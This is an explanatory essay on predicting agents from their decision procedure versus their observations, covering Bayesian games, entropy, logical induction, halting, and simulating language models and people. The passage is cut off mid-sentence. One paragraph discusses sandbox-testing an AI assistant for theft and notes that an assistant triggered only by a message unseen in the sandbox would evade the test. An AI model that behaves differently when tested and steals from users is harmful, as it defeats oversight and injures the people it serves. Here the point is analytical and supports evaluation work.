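# Knowing an agent's decision procedure versus knowing its observations

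## An agent's action depends on its procedure and its inputs

In computer science and game theory, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Examples include a person, a firm, a robot and a language model working on someone's code. An agent's action depends on its decision procedure, which is the fixed rule that turns its inputs into an action, and on the inputs themselves. Someone can know the procedure completely without knowing the inputs. The publisher of a chess program has all of its code but does not know what move the program is making on a stranger's laptop, because the publisher cannot see the board.

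How much can someone in the publisher's position work out? Game theorists, statisticians, cryptographers and AI researchers have all encountered versions of this question, mostly under different names. It now matters in practice for language models, because some developers release all of a model's parameters to the public and many copies of one model can run at once on different inputs.

### The formula

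The textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines the standard terms. A percept is what an agent perceives at a given instant, and a percept sequence is the complete history of its percepts. The agent function maps each possible percept sequence to an action, and the agent program is the code that implements this function on a machine. In the chapter's example, a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares sucks if its current square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. In principle, a table with a row for each percept sequence could represent any agent function, though the table would be infinite without a limit on the length of the sequences. An action can depend on the whole percept sequence so far but not on anything the agent hasn't perceived.

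For present purposes it helps to cut the history in two and to add a place for chance:

a = f(o, m, r)

Here a is the action, f the decision procedure, o the current observation, m the agent's memory (whatever it has kept from earlier) and r any random draw it makes, such as a coin toss.

Two robots run identical code that makes them turn left when shown a red card and right when shown a blue card. An experimenter takes them into separate rooms and shows a red card to one and a blue card to the other, so one turns left and the other turns right. A person outside who has read the code knows what each card would lead to, but doesn't know which robot saw which card and so cannot say which one turned left. Rereading the code doesn't help, because the experimenter dealt the cards after the code was finished.

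"Having the full algorithm" therefore means having the code, its constants, all parameters fixed by training, the rule for updating memory, and the method for making random draws, including their probabilities. It does not include the actual observation, the contents of memory, or the result of the draw. Someone who has those as well has everything that determines the action, but does not yet know the action if the computation is long. Philosophers call this remaining uncertainty logical uncertainty.

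Missing inputs matter much more for some agents than for others. The same textbook chapter describes a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If something takes the ball from its grasp on the way, the beetle carries on and goes through the motions of plugging the nest without it. Anyone who knows the beetle's routine can predict this step without knowing whether the beetle still has the ball. In contrast, after enough experience, a learning agent's behaviour can become effectively independent of the knowledge its designer built in, according to the chapter. Most of the information needed to predict its behaviour is then in m.

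The division between f and m is partly a convention, since one could count a snapshot of a robot's memory as part of its program. A workable test is whether an item can differ between two copies of the agent. If it can, it is an input.

The functional representation lemma justifies treating a random agent as a deterministic one with an extra random input, r. It states that for any two random quantities X and Y there is a third, Z, independent of X, such that Y is a function of X and Z. If X is the observation and memory, Y is the action and Z is the random draw r, this gives the formula above. *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems* (Li and El Gamal, 2017) gives a construction simple enough to carry out by hand. For each possible action, it draws an independent random number from the exponential distribution (the one that describes waiting times). It then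 divides each number by the probability that the agent takes that action on that input, and picks the action with the smallest result. This picks each action with exactly the probability that the agent would take it.

*Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) treats Z as the random coins of an algorithm. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) instead uses the fact that any randomized algorithm can be simulated by choosing a deterministic algorithm at random before the input arrives. For example, a robot that turns left on a red card with probability 0.7 behaves just like one that draws a rulebook at random before it sees the card and then follows it exactly. Someone who reads the robot's code knows the probability of each rulebook but not which one was drawn.

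### Types and strategies

Game theory arrived at the same division in a different way. Until the 1960s, it dealt almost entirely with games in which every player knew the full rules, including everyone's payoffs, though real competitors seldom do. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) considered two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. Each firm's price depends on what it expects the rival's costs to be, on what it thinks the rival expects its costs to be, and so on without end.

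Harsanyi replaced the endless chain of expectations with a single probability distribution by imagining a lottery held before play begins. The lottery assigns each player a type, which is all the private information that player has when choosing. Each player learns only its own type, but everyone knows the lottery's odds.

In a game with incomplete information, a strategy is a function that gives an action for each type the player might have. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Static Games with Incomplete Information* illustrates this with a firm that may hire a worker of high or low ability. Only the worker knows which. The worker has four strategies: always work, always shirk, work only if ability is high, or work only if ability is low.

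In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type of every player takes the action that is best for it on average, given the other players' strategies and its beliefs about their types.

This idea rests on a large assumption, stated in course notes from the University of British Columbia, that each player knows the strategy rules the others use. The player does not know the others' types. In the hiring example, suppose that the worker works if able and shirks if not, and that three workers in four are able. The firm gains 1 from an able worker who works and loses 1 on a less able worker who shirks, so hiring is worth ¾ − ¼ = ½ on average, against 0 for not hiring, and the firm hires. Although it knows the worker's decision procedure perfectly, it gets a shirker one time in four.

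An observer who doesn't know an agent's type can face the same uncertainty as one who doesn't know its strategy. In another of MIT OpenCourseWare's examples, a thief has hidden a stolen object either inside a car or in its trunk, and a policeman has time to check only one place. In equilibrium, the thief picks each place with equal probability. Suppose instead that there are a hundred possible thieves, fifty with a slight private preference for the trunk and fifty with one for the inside, and that each follows that preference. The policeman knows this rule but can't tell the thieves apart, so he faces the same even odds. On MIT OpenCourseWare's reading, he is unsure of the thief's strategy in the original game and of the thief's type in the second. Harsanyi's purification theorem shows that this kind of replacement works quite generally.

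So strategy corresponds to f, and type to the inputs to f that the other players do not have. The match isn't perfect, because Harsanyi's types include a player's payoffs as well as its information. A preference that a programmer would write into the code may therefore be part of the type for a game theorist. Brown University's *Bayesian Games* (2025) even assumes, for simplicity, that private information concerns only payoffs. To translate between the two vocabularies, one has to ask whether the other players can see the preference. If it is in code that everyone has read, it is part of the strategy.

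Types in these games can be correlated, so that a player learns something about another player's type from its own. The robots' cards can be correlated too. Suppose the robots' code includes the fact that the experimenter has exactly one red card and one blue. The robot with the red card can then infer that its twin has the blue card and, since the twin runs the same code, that the twin will turn right. The person outside, who knows the code but not which robot has which card, can infer only that the robots will turn opposite ways. If the experimenter had instead tossed a separate coin to choose each card, neither robot could have inferred anything about the other's card from its own.

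### The same code with different ends

Identical robots can turn different ways without having different goals. Skalse (2018), in *Two agents can have the same source code*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argued that agents with identical code can also have different goals. Skalse defines a utility function as one that assigns a number to each possible state of the world, and says an agent optimises a utility function if it pushes its environment towards states with higher numbers. If two copies of an agent with a goal like "gain resources" share an environment, each pushes towards a world in which it has the resources itself. Those are different worlds, so by Skalse's definition the copies are optimising different utility functions.

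Several commenters on the post traced the cause to the word "I". Robert Miles pointed out that "maximise the resources that I have control over" does not assign numbers to states of the world until someone specifies which agent "I" refers to. Vaniver gave the example of Alice and Bob, clones who each want dollars in their own wallet. They end up fighting over dollars because cloning did not make both sets of pointers lead to the same wallet. In the notation used here, the code contains a function of two arguments, the world and the self, and the self is supplied as an input. Someone who reads only the code therefore does not know which agent the goal refers to.

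Chris van Merwijk thought that two identical worms in different places already have different utility functions, even without explicit self-reference. The commenter philh replied that, on Skalse's definitions, such agents would be optimising the same function through different actions. That seems right for agents whose goal concerns a shared state of the world, such as two robots that both want the lights off in one building, but it is less clear for agents that learn from reward. Linda Linsefors observed that each copy of such an agent works for its own reward signal, and that the two signals are physically different whether or not the code contains explicit self-reference.

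The commenter cousin_it objected to the whole argument, holding that very smart agents would not stay in this position. Before seeing any observation, such an agent would rewrite itself to pursue a sum of all its copies' interests, each weighted by its probability of being that copy. Identical programs reason identically until their inputs differ, so the copies would hardly need to bargain. Van Merwijk answered that an agent may need observations before it can change its own code, may not know that it has copies, and may have an architecture that makes the change difficult. In reply, cousin_it said the claim was mostly about idealised agents. Skalse's point therefore still holds for ordinary programs, which do not rewrite their goals at startup.

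### Measuring what the inputs leave open

To say how much a person lacks, or how much an action gives away, one needs a unit. Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain a quantity is. If its possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, since one can usually guess the result. A fair die has log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

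The preimage of an output is the set of inputs for which a known procedure produces that output. Suppose someone rolls a fair die out of sight and announces only "even" or "odd". The preimage of "even" is {2, 4, 6}. The probability of an output is the sum of the probabilities of the inputs in its preimage (Battigalli, 2023, *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*), so the probability of "even" is 3 × ⅙, or ½.

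Mutual information is the average number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Before the announcement, the listener has 2.58 bits of uncertainty about the die. Afterwards, three equally likely numbers remain, which leaves log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so the announcement carried 1 bit. When a procedure is deterministic, as this one is, the mutual information between its input and output equals the entropy of the output.

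The words "on average" matter because one announcement can be more informative than another. If the person instead announces "six" or "not six", "six" settles the matter, while "not six" leaves five possibilities, or about 2.32 bits of uncertainty. Because "six" is rare, the announcement gives only about 0.65 bits on average, less than "even" or "odd".

If a single robot is equally likely to see either card, the person outside is missing 1 bit, which they could get by seeing which way the robot turns. Randomness can make the turn uninformative. Suppose the robot also tosses a fair coin and, on tails, does the opposite of what the card calls for. A left turn is then equally likely after red and after blue, so the action and the card have zero mutual information. Someone who saw both the coin and the turn could still work out the card.

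The same measures can state the lemma about randomness compactly. *Information Spectrum Converse for Minimum Entropy Couplings and Functional Representations* (2023) expresses "determined by" as zero remaining entropy and "independent of" as zero mutual information. For an agent, this means that no uncertainty about a remains once o, m and r are known, and that r alone carries no information about o and m.

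### Weights, context and sampling in a language model

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights are the numbers that training has fixed. Stanford HAI's *What are Weights?* describes a trained model as essentially a particular configuration of billions of these values. The weights and the code that runs them make up f.

The context is the text the model is given before it writes. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* lists what goes into the context: system instructions, tool descriptions, outside data and the conversation history. All of this is input, even the developer's standing instructions, which a user may never see and might well think of as part of the program. Two products built on the same weights can behave quite differently because their developers wrote different instructions, and a person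 who downloads the weights doesn't get those instructions with them.

The weights use the context to produce a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. To get probabilities, the program raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Suppose a model has instructions to answer with a direction, and its context contains the words "red card". Only two tokens have any real chance, "left" with a logit of 4 and "right" with a logit of 1, so "left" gets about 95% and "right" about 5%. The program usually picks the token by a random draw, which is r. It then adds the token to the context and repeats the whole step, so an early draw can affect everything after it.

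A model's weights do not change while it answers, so anything it keeps from one session to the next has to be stored elsewhere. Anthropic describes agents that write notes to a file outside the context and load them again later. An agent playing a Pokémon game kept tallies over thousands of steps and maps of the regions it had explored, and it read its notes after each context reset. Other agents hold only file paths or web links and fetch the material when they need it. Predicting what such an agent will do requires its opening instructions, its notes, and the files as they stood when the agent opened them.

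Anthropic also describes a lead agent that hands parts of a task to sub-agents, each with a clean context. A sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens on its search and return a summary of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Even when both agents run on the same weights, the lead agent is roughly in the position of the person outside the robots' rooms. It has the same procedure as the sub-agent but only a summary of what the sub-agent read.

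## Three reasons a prediction can fail: unknown procedure, unknown observations, unfinished computation

The lead agent lacks only some of its sub-agent's inputs. Other predictors lack the procedure, and some have both the procedure and the inputs but still can't predict what will happen. An example with doors shows how these cases differ.

### The door example

An electronic lock reads a number from a badge and runs a program that either opens the door or keeps it shut. Ada, Ben and Cleo are each watching a different door with such a lock, and each gives a 50% probability that their door will open.

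Ada, Ben and Cleo are each trying to predict whether a lock will open for a badge. Ada can see that the badge number is 4,172, but she doesn't know whether her lock's program opens for even or odd numbers, and she thinks the two equally likely. Ben has read his lock's code and knows that it opens for even numbers, but he can't see the badge number, and half of the badges in his building are even. Cleo knows both the code and the badge number. Her lock uses the number as a position in the binary expansion of pi and opens if the digit there is 1, but the number is a hundred digits long and nobody has computed that digit.

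Ada needs to read the code. A faster computer wouldn't help her, since she already knows what each program would do with 4,172. Ben needs to see the badge, because if he ran the code on every badge in the building, he would learn only that half of them open the door. Cleo already knows the code and the input, so she needs to compute the digit. If all three wait and watch instead, Ada will learn which program her lock runs, Ben will learn whether the badge number was even, and Cleo will learn a digit of pi.

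The obstacles can also combine. Someone who knows neither which of Ada's two programs is running nor whether the badge number is even will say 50%. Reading only the code or seeing only the badge leaves the prediction at 50%. Information can therefore be necessary for a better prediction even if it doesn't change the prediction by itself.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference between Ben and Cleo with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. A person who knows its algorithm may be unsure of the output because a coin toss they didn't see determined the input, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even and they haven't worked it out. Thinking without new observations can remove the uncertainty about pi but not the uncertainty about the coin. A laptop can find that digit in about a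 second, but no one can currently compute Cleo's, so logical uncertainty depends on how much computing a person has done or can do.

### Why ordinary probability has no room for Cleo

The entropy of the action, the usual measure of missing information, is 0 bits for Cleo because the code and the badge number determine the action. It is 1 bit each for Ada and Ben.

Probability theory assigns degrees of belief to the ways the world could be. The badge number is even in some of these and odd in others, so Ben can put half his belief on even and half on odd. The digit of pi at Cleo's position, however, is the same in every possible world.

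The rules of probability raise the same problem. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. In logic, "A implies B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Suppose Cleo's digit is 1. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is 1", because both are true, so Cleo must be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is 0, the same argument requires her to be certain of that, so in neither case can she assign 50% without breaking the rules. The rules apply only to someone who already knows every logical consequence of what they know, an assumption called logical omniscience.

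According to Garrabrant and colleagues, people have recognised this problem since at least 1950, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote about it. Several later proposals suspend the rule until someone has proved that A implies B. That permits Cleo's 50%, but it would equally permit 3% or 99%, and it doesn't tell her which to choose. As late as 2015, the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015) stated that no satisfactory theory of such reasoning existed. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a research group that worked on the theory of safe AI.)

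Under the ordinary rules of probability, no program can compute the correct probability of every statement in arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows this first for a standard framework that gives probability 1 to every arithmetical truth. If a formula of arithmetic could define these probabilities, it could also define truth as "having probability 1", which a theorem of Alfred Tarski's rules out. So no formula defines them, and therefore no program computes them. The paper then considers a weaker requirement that ties the probabilities to what is provable instead of what is true. A formula can define some probabilities of this weaker kind, but still no program can compute them.

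A program that ran long enough would find Cleo's single digit, so the digit is computable in this sense. The result concerns a method that covers all statements at once and obeys the rules exactly.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues dropped the requirement that probabilities obey the rules at every moment. In their scheme, a program revises its probabilities each day, and they become fully consistent only in the limit.

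The scheme works like a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the statement's current probability. A separate process gradually lists proven theorems. By day n, for example, it might have listed every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. Traders are programs that place orders based on the prices so far. A trader's computing time on day n can grow with n, but no faster than some fixed power of n.

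Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has spent at most $5 before its shares are certain to pay. From then on it gains 50 cents a day forever. A trader exploits the market if it can gain without limit but lose only a limited amount, judged by every assignment of true and false that the theorems listed so far allow. A market that no such trader can exploit is called a logical inductor.

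An old argument for the ordinary rules of probability is that anyone whose probabilities break them will accept some set of bets that is certain to lose money. Cleo's 50% breaks them, so such a set of bets exists, but finding it requires computing the digit. Logical induction relaxes the standard by requiring only that bettors with limited computing time cannot exploit her probabilities.

The paper also gives an algorithm that meets this standard. It goes through a list of all the permitted traders, adding more of them each day. It caps what each can lose, gives less weight to those further down the list, and merges all their orders into one. Then it searches for prices at which the merged order can earn at most a tiny amount, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices might not exist if a trader's orders could jump as prices changed. For example, the statement "the price of this statement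 today is below 50 cents" is true and pays $1 if its price is below 50 cents, and otherwise it is false and pays nothing. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would profit at every price. The definition therefore requires orders to change gradually with the price, so that between buying and selling there is a price at which the trader does neither.

The guarantees apply to sequences of statements, such as a list of claims that each say a particular decimal digit of pi is a 7, with the positions growing very fast. If no efficient method predicts these digits, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches 10 cents. For binary digits it approaches 50 cents, so a logical inductor would arrive at Cleo's 50% for a long run of badges like hers.

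A logical inductor can also learn a program's general behaviour long before anyone could run it. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists. For large enough n, the inductor will by day n give a probability near 1 to "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2", even if running the program on n would take until day n^100. The probabilities it gives to the three separate outputs will also add up to about 1. An observer in this position can rule out most actions without knowing which one the agent will take.

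A good probability for each case can still look poor over many cases. In the paper's example, statements come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more, and every statement in a group depends on the same distant digit. Each statement should get a probability of about 50%, but if the digit for a group of a billion is even, all billion statements turn out to be true. Likewise, if a thousand doors used Cleo's badge number and code, she should give each door a 50% chance of opening but expect either all of them or none to open.

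Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, suggests a use for such probabilities. Some programs in the theory of cooperation cooperate only if they can prove that the other program will. A program facing unfamiliar code may need a degree of confidence before it has any proof, and it could use the probability assigned to "the other program cooperates".

The guarantees don't give a date by which the price of a chosen statement will be good, and no general timetable can exist. Suppose a program could name, for every provable statement and every price below $1, a day after which the statement would always trade above that price. The price of an unprovable statement eventually settles below $1, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. A program could then decide whether any given statement has a proof by searching for a proof while watching for a missed deadline, but no program can decide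 this for every statement.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues themselves call it impractical. Users cannot direct it towards a question they care about, such as Cleo's digit. It is also not guaranteed to give sensible answers about what would follow if an agent did something that its code and inputs rule out, and an agent comparing its own options may need such answers. The algorithm is best regarded as a standard for good reasoning about unfinished computations, and as evidence that a program can meet that standard.

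### The halting problem

Cleo's lock would eventually reach its answer, but some programs never finish. Determining which ones is called the halting problem, and in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can solve it. His argument can be explained using doors.

Suppose someone has written a predictor that, given any lock program and any badge, correctly reports whether the door will ever open. A locksmith builds a lock that reads badges with program text on them. When someone presents a badge, the lock runs the predictor to check whether a lock running that text would open for a badge carrying the same text. If the predictor reports "opens", the new lock runs forever without opening. If it reports "stays shut", the new lock opens.

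The locksmith then prints the new lock's own program on a badge and presents it to the lock. The door does the opposite of whatever the predictor reports, so a perfect predictor cannot exist. The predictor had the whole program and the whole input, so complete information isn't enough to predict what every program will do.

The theorem doesn't make any particular lock unpredictable. If a lock times out after ten seconds, anyone with its code and the badge number can find out what it will do by running a copy for ten seconds. Real devices usually have such limits, and then the obstacle is the amount of computation required. Working backwards from an action to an input can also be infeasible, because some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but infeasible to invert.

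A predictor can also assign good probabilities when it can't be certain. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that if an efficient method generates programs that all halt, a logical inductor comes to assign each of them a high probability of halting, often long before anyone could run it to the end. If a program never halts but no proof of this exists, the probability that it halts at some time stays above zero. But the probability that it halts within any time limit that a program can calculate falls towards zero. Someone watching a door with such a lock could never justifiably be certain that it will stay shut, but could reasonably stop waiting for it to open.

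### Turning an unknown procedure into an unknown input

The distinction between Ada's case and Ben's is less firm than the distinction between either of those and Cleo's. Suppose Ada writes one longer program that takes two inputs, a switch and a badge number. It opens for even numbers when the switch is at 0 and for odd numbers when it is at 1. Ada knows the whole program but not the switch setting, which is an input, so she is now in Ben's position. Ordinary computers work in much the same way, since a processor follows fixed rules and takes in software as data.

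In 1967, Harsanyi showed how to treat ignorance of another player's payoffs as ignorance of an earlier move in the game. He modeled each player's type, which includes their payoffs, as the result of a lottery. Game theorists could then use the methods they already had for games in which players don't see some earlier moves, such as the dealing of cards.

To make this general, Harsanyi first had to reduce several kinds of ignorance to one. A player may not know what results the available strategies would have, how much another player values those results, or which strategies the other player can use. In one of his examples, an army doesn't know how many guns the enemy has. If "fire half the guns" counts as a strategy, the army doesn't know how much damage it would do. If "fire 500 guns" counts as a strategy, the army doesn't know whether the enemy can carry it out. Harsanyi treated an unavailable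 strategy as an available one with a payoff so low that nobody would choose it. All of these cases then become ignorance of a payoff function.

He then rewrote each player's unknown payoff function as a function that everyone knows, with some unknown numbers in it. Those numbers, together with whatever determines the player's beliefs, make up the player's type, which corresponds to the position of Ada's switch.

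The construction still requires everyone to know a procedure, the larger function, as well as the odds of the lottery. In the basic version, the players' beliefs must also be consistent with a single lottery, and Harsanyi acknowledged that they sometimes aren't. He credited Reinhard Selten with a version that doesn't need this condition, in which each possible type is a separate player. The odds are easy to estimate when there are two programs and someone has installed both many times, but they are much harder to justify for a strange machine that could be running almost anything.

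Treating Cleo's problem as an unknown input too would misdescribe it. She could pretend that a coin toss had set the digit and get the right probability, but this would leave out that she already has everything she needs to work out the answer. It would also suggest that the door might have done otherwise with the same code and badge. Harsanyi's model can't represent her difficulty, because its players calculate their best strategies without any limit on computing. Garrabrant and colleagues propose logical inductors as a replacement for such ideal reasoners in game theory. They add that the same market could trade in statements about a webcam image alongside statements of arithmetic, so one set of prices could cover both Ben's question and Cleo's.

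Missing information and missing computation are therefore different in kind. The division between procedure and observation depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the program, but it still matters in practice because a procedure usually stays the same across cases and observations usually change. Suppose Ada and Ben each have to predict a hundred openings, each with a fresh badge that is equally likely to be odd or even. Ada sees every badge and is missing 1 bit in total. Once she has read the code or watched the door once, she can predict all the rest. Ben is missing 100 bits, one for each badge, and seeing one badge doesn't help him predict the next.

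If someone tossed a coin before each opening to choose Ada's program, she would also be missing 100 bits, even though we would still call the missing information the program. How often the missing information changes and how many cases share it therefore matter more than whether it counts as code. The label "program" is especially unhelpful for language models, whose context can contain instructions that work much like a program.

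The two kinds of missing information also differ in how an agent could reveal them. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* considers artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with abilities as broad as a person's, that might make copies of themselves for their counterparts to inspect. Anyone who inspected a copy of Ben's lock would learn the rule it follows, but not which badge someone had just held up to the original, unless the lock kept a record and the copy included it.

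## What simulation yields when the inputs are missing

Suppose Ben gets a copy of his lock that contains no such record. He can run the copy as often as he likes, but he has to supply a badge number each time. This is an example of simulation, which means running a copy of an agent's decision procedure on supplied inputs to see what it does.

Half the badges in Ben's building have even numbers, so he tosses a coin, shows the copy an even number on heads and an odd one on tails, and watches whether it opens. The copy and the real door each open half the time, independently of each other, so the probability that both open is ¼, and the probability that only the copy opens is also ¼. When Ben sees the copy open, the chance that the real door will open is therefore still ½.

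### Why simulation adds no information about private inputs

The same holds for any agent. Let O be the agent's private inputs, K everything the simulator knows beforehand (including the agent's procedure), and S the full record of the simulation, including the inputs the simulator chose. The simulator produces S from K and any random draws R it makes, so S = g(K, R) for some function g. R is independent of O.

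Now fix what the simulator knows at some particular k. Only R can still make a difference to S, and R has the same probabilities whatever the agent observed. For every possible observation o and every possible record s,

P(S = s | O = o, K = k) = P(g(k, R) = s) = P(S = s | K = k)

Evidence that is equally likely under every hypothesis gives no reason to prefer one hypothesis to another. By Bayes' rule, then,

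P(O = o | S = s, K = k) = P(O = o | K = k)

The simulator's probabilities for O are the same after the simulation as before it. In terms of mutual information,

I(O; S | K) = 0

where the bar means "for someone who already knows K". The same argument covers the agent's action, as long as the simulator's random draws are separate from the agent's own.

More runs don't help, because S can include a million of them. Questioning the copy doesn't help either. A lead agent could run a copy of its sub-agent on made-up search results and ask what it had found, but the copy would only summarize the made-up results. Choosing the inputs cleverly also makes no difference. If Ben picks badges according to the odds he already believes, the average over many runs will match those odds. If he shows the copy three even badges for every odd one and takes the results at face value, he will wrongly expect the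 door to open 75% of the time.

K may already contain information about O. The robot with the red card knows before it simulates anything that its twin has the blue one. The proof also assumes that no new information arrives during the run. If the copy can look up the building's badge records while it runs, Ben may well learn the badge number, but he will have learned it from the records. Watching the real door can also be informative, because its behavior depends on the real badge.

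Some work on simulation assumes that the simulator has the agent's inputs. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which a player can pay to simulate another and so learn what it will do. In the paper's example, Alice is deciding whether to trust an AI assistant with her savings of $100,000, and she can pay a programmer $7,000 to run it in a sandbox and see whether it would steal them. This works if the code alone determines whether the assistant steals, but it would fail if the assistant stole only after receiving a message that the sandboxed copy never gets.

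### What simulation can supply

People can use simulation to work out the consequences of facts they already have, so Cleo, unlike Ben, would benefit from simulating her lock if she could run its program to the end. This doesn't contradict the proof, because K already determines her digit of pi, and mutual information covers only what K doesn't determine.

These consequences can be useful. A weak chess player who runs a strong program on a position gets a better move than they could have found alone, though they learn nothing about the position on a stranger's laptop. Someone who wanted a digit of pi could likewise simulate a mathematician. That would take at least as much computing as the mathematician's own calculation, so it makes sense only for someone who has the mathematician's program and doesn't know a method for finding the digit.

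Sometimes an input that seems to be missing can be worked out from known facts. Suppose Ben's building numbers each day's visitor badge by running a published program on the date. Ben can then simulate both the numbering program and the lock, and predict exactly what the door will do. If a clerk picks the number from a drawer instead, Ben can't learn it by simulating the lock or the numbering program.

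### The table of inputs and actions

Someone who lacks the real input can still run the procedure on every input it might have received and tabulate the resulting actions. For example, a delivery robot has a sensor that gives one of four weather readings. An observer who has the robot's code but can't see the sensor runs a copy of the code on each reading. The last two columns show the observer's prior, which is the probabilities they give the readings before seeing what the robot does. The observer takes these from weather records, not from the code.

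| Reading | Lights | Route | Prior in July | Prior in January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | On | Road | 70% | 30% |
| Rain | On | Road | 28% | 20% |
| Snow | On | Tunnel | 1% | 30% |
| Ice | On | None (stays in depot) | 1% | 20% |

The lights are on in every row, so the observer can predict them with certainty without knowing the reading. The route varies, so the observer adds up the probabilities of the rows that lead to each route. In July this gives 98% for the road, 1% for the tunnel and 1% for staying put. In January it gives 50%, 30% and 20%. The robot's code and the table are the same in both months.

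If the procedure makes random draws, each row contains probabilities instead of a single action. The general formula is

P(a) = sum over all inputs o of P(o) × P(a | o)

Suppose the robot tosses two coins when it rains and takes the tunnel if both land heads. The rain row is then 75% road and 25% tunnel. The January forecast becomes 30% + 15% = 45% for the road and 30% + 5% = 35% for the tunnel.

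Predictions that hold in every row don't depend on the observer's prior, so an observer who is badly wrong about the weather will still be right about the lights. The observer can also rule out any action that appears in no row. Often, reading the code is enough, and there is no need to run the copy. If the code switches on the lights before it reads the sensor, the reading can't affect them. Similarly, if the program running a language model always stops after 1,000 tokens, no answer will be longer, whatever the context. But the table is only reliable if it covers every possible input. If the sensor can also report a fault, the table is missing a row, and the lights might be off in it.

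### Long inputs

The table grows exponentially with the length of the input. If the robot chooses its route from its last ten readings instead of one, there are 4¹⁰ possible inputs, or about a million. With thirty readings there are about 10¹⁸, and a computer that filled in a million rows a second would need roughly 36,500 years to finish. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table would need about 10⁴⁷ rows to cover every context of just ten tokens.

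When there are too many possible inputs to list, the usual solution is to sample. The observer draws inputs at random from the prior, runs the copy on each, and counts the actions. With 10,000 draws, the estimated probability of an action will usually be within one percentage point of the figure that a full table of inputs and actions would give. This accuracy depends on the number of draws, not on the number of possible inputs.

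Simulation with random inputs is much weaker as a way to show that all rows agree. Suppose a building has a million badge numbers, all equally likely, and its lock opens for even numbers and for a single odd master number. The chance that 10,000 random runs include the master number is about 1%. A tester who sees no exception in those runs can reasonably conclude that exceptions make up less than about 0.03% of cases, but not that there are none. Even that estimate applies only if real badges are drawn with the same probabilities as the test badges, which isn't the case when a burglar has learned the master number.

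### Where the prior comes from

The decision procedure rarely supplies the prior over inputs. The robot's code may contain a rule for snow but not how often it snows. If one observer uses the weather odds for July and another uses those for January, they will disagree about the route. More simulation can't settle this, because they already agree on what the robot would do in each kind of weather. Harsanyi's basic model avoids this problem only by assuming that all the players know the odds of each type.

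If nothing is known about the inputs and each is given the same probability, the result depends on how one lists them. With four equally likely readings, the robot takes the road with probability 50%. If the sensor distinguishes drizzle from downpour, and the robot takes the road in both, there are five readings and the probability becomes 60%.

To forecast an action, the observer needs only the total probability of each action's preimage, not a complete prior. The robot takes the road in both clear weather and rain, for example, so only their combined probability matters. A rough prior can also give a useful range. If the observer is sure only that the chance of snow is between 10% and 40%, then the chance of the tunnel is also between 10% and 40%.

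### Filling in the inputs from one's own situation

People seldom write out such tables to predict each other. They often imagine being in the other person's place, and some philosophers think this is the main way people understand other minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) traces the modern version of this view, simulation theory, to papers that Robert Gordon and Jane Heal published in 1986. Alvin Goldman became another leading defender.

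According to simulation theory, someone who wants to predict a chess opponent's move imagines having the opponent's beliefs and goals, uses their own decision-making to choose a move on that basis, and attributes the decision to the opponent. The main rival view, called theory-theory, holds that people apply general rules about minds, usually without being aware of them. One such rule is that people normally do what they believe will get them what they want. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared theory-theory to predicting how an aeroplane will behave by calculating from aerodynamics. They compared simulation, in which the predictor's own mind serves as the model, to building a model aeroplane and testing it.

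People can therefore use their decision procedure to make predictions without being able to describe it, as long as the other person's procedure is similar. Daniel Dennett objected that someone who pretends to be a suspension bridge in the wind can draw only on what they know about physics, and that pretending to have another person's beliefs should be no different. Heal and Goldman replied that people differ from bridges because one human mind can run much the same process as another. Heal accepted, however, that imagination can show what a person who wants sushi will do if they believe a certain restaurant sells it, but not how a drug will affect their thinking. In the notation used here, the drug changes f, so running one's own f would give the wrong result.

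Even if the two procedures match perfectly, the predictor still has to supply the inputs. Simulation theorists hold that by default people attribute their own current states of mind to the other person without adjustment. In effect, they read only the row of the table for their own inputs and give it a probability of 100%. When people notice a relevant difference, they adjust. Someone who finds one candidate in an election obviously better may recall what an acquaintance has said, or even how the acquaintance dresses and eats, and try to imagine voting as that person would. They have to keep their own preferences out of the simulation, which takes effort. Simulation theory therefore predicts that people will often mistakenly attribute their own knowledge and opinions to others.

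### The curse of knowledge

Economists and psychologists call one such mistake the curse of knowledge: people who know something overestimate how much others know or could work out. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, had 51 students read reports on eight real companies from the start of 1980 and forecast each company's earnings for that year. Other students then read the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in, and earned money for guessing the first group's average forecast. They had everything that the first group had seen, plus one figure that they should have ignored. The paper models their guesses as

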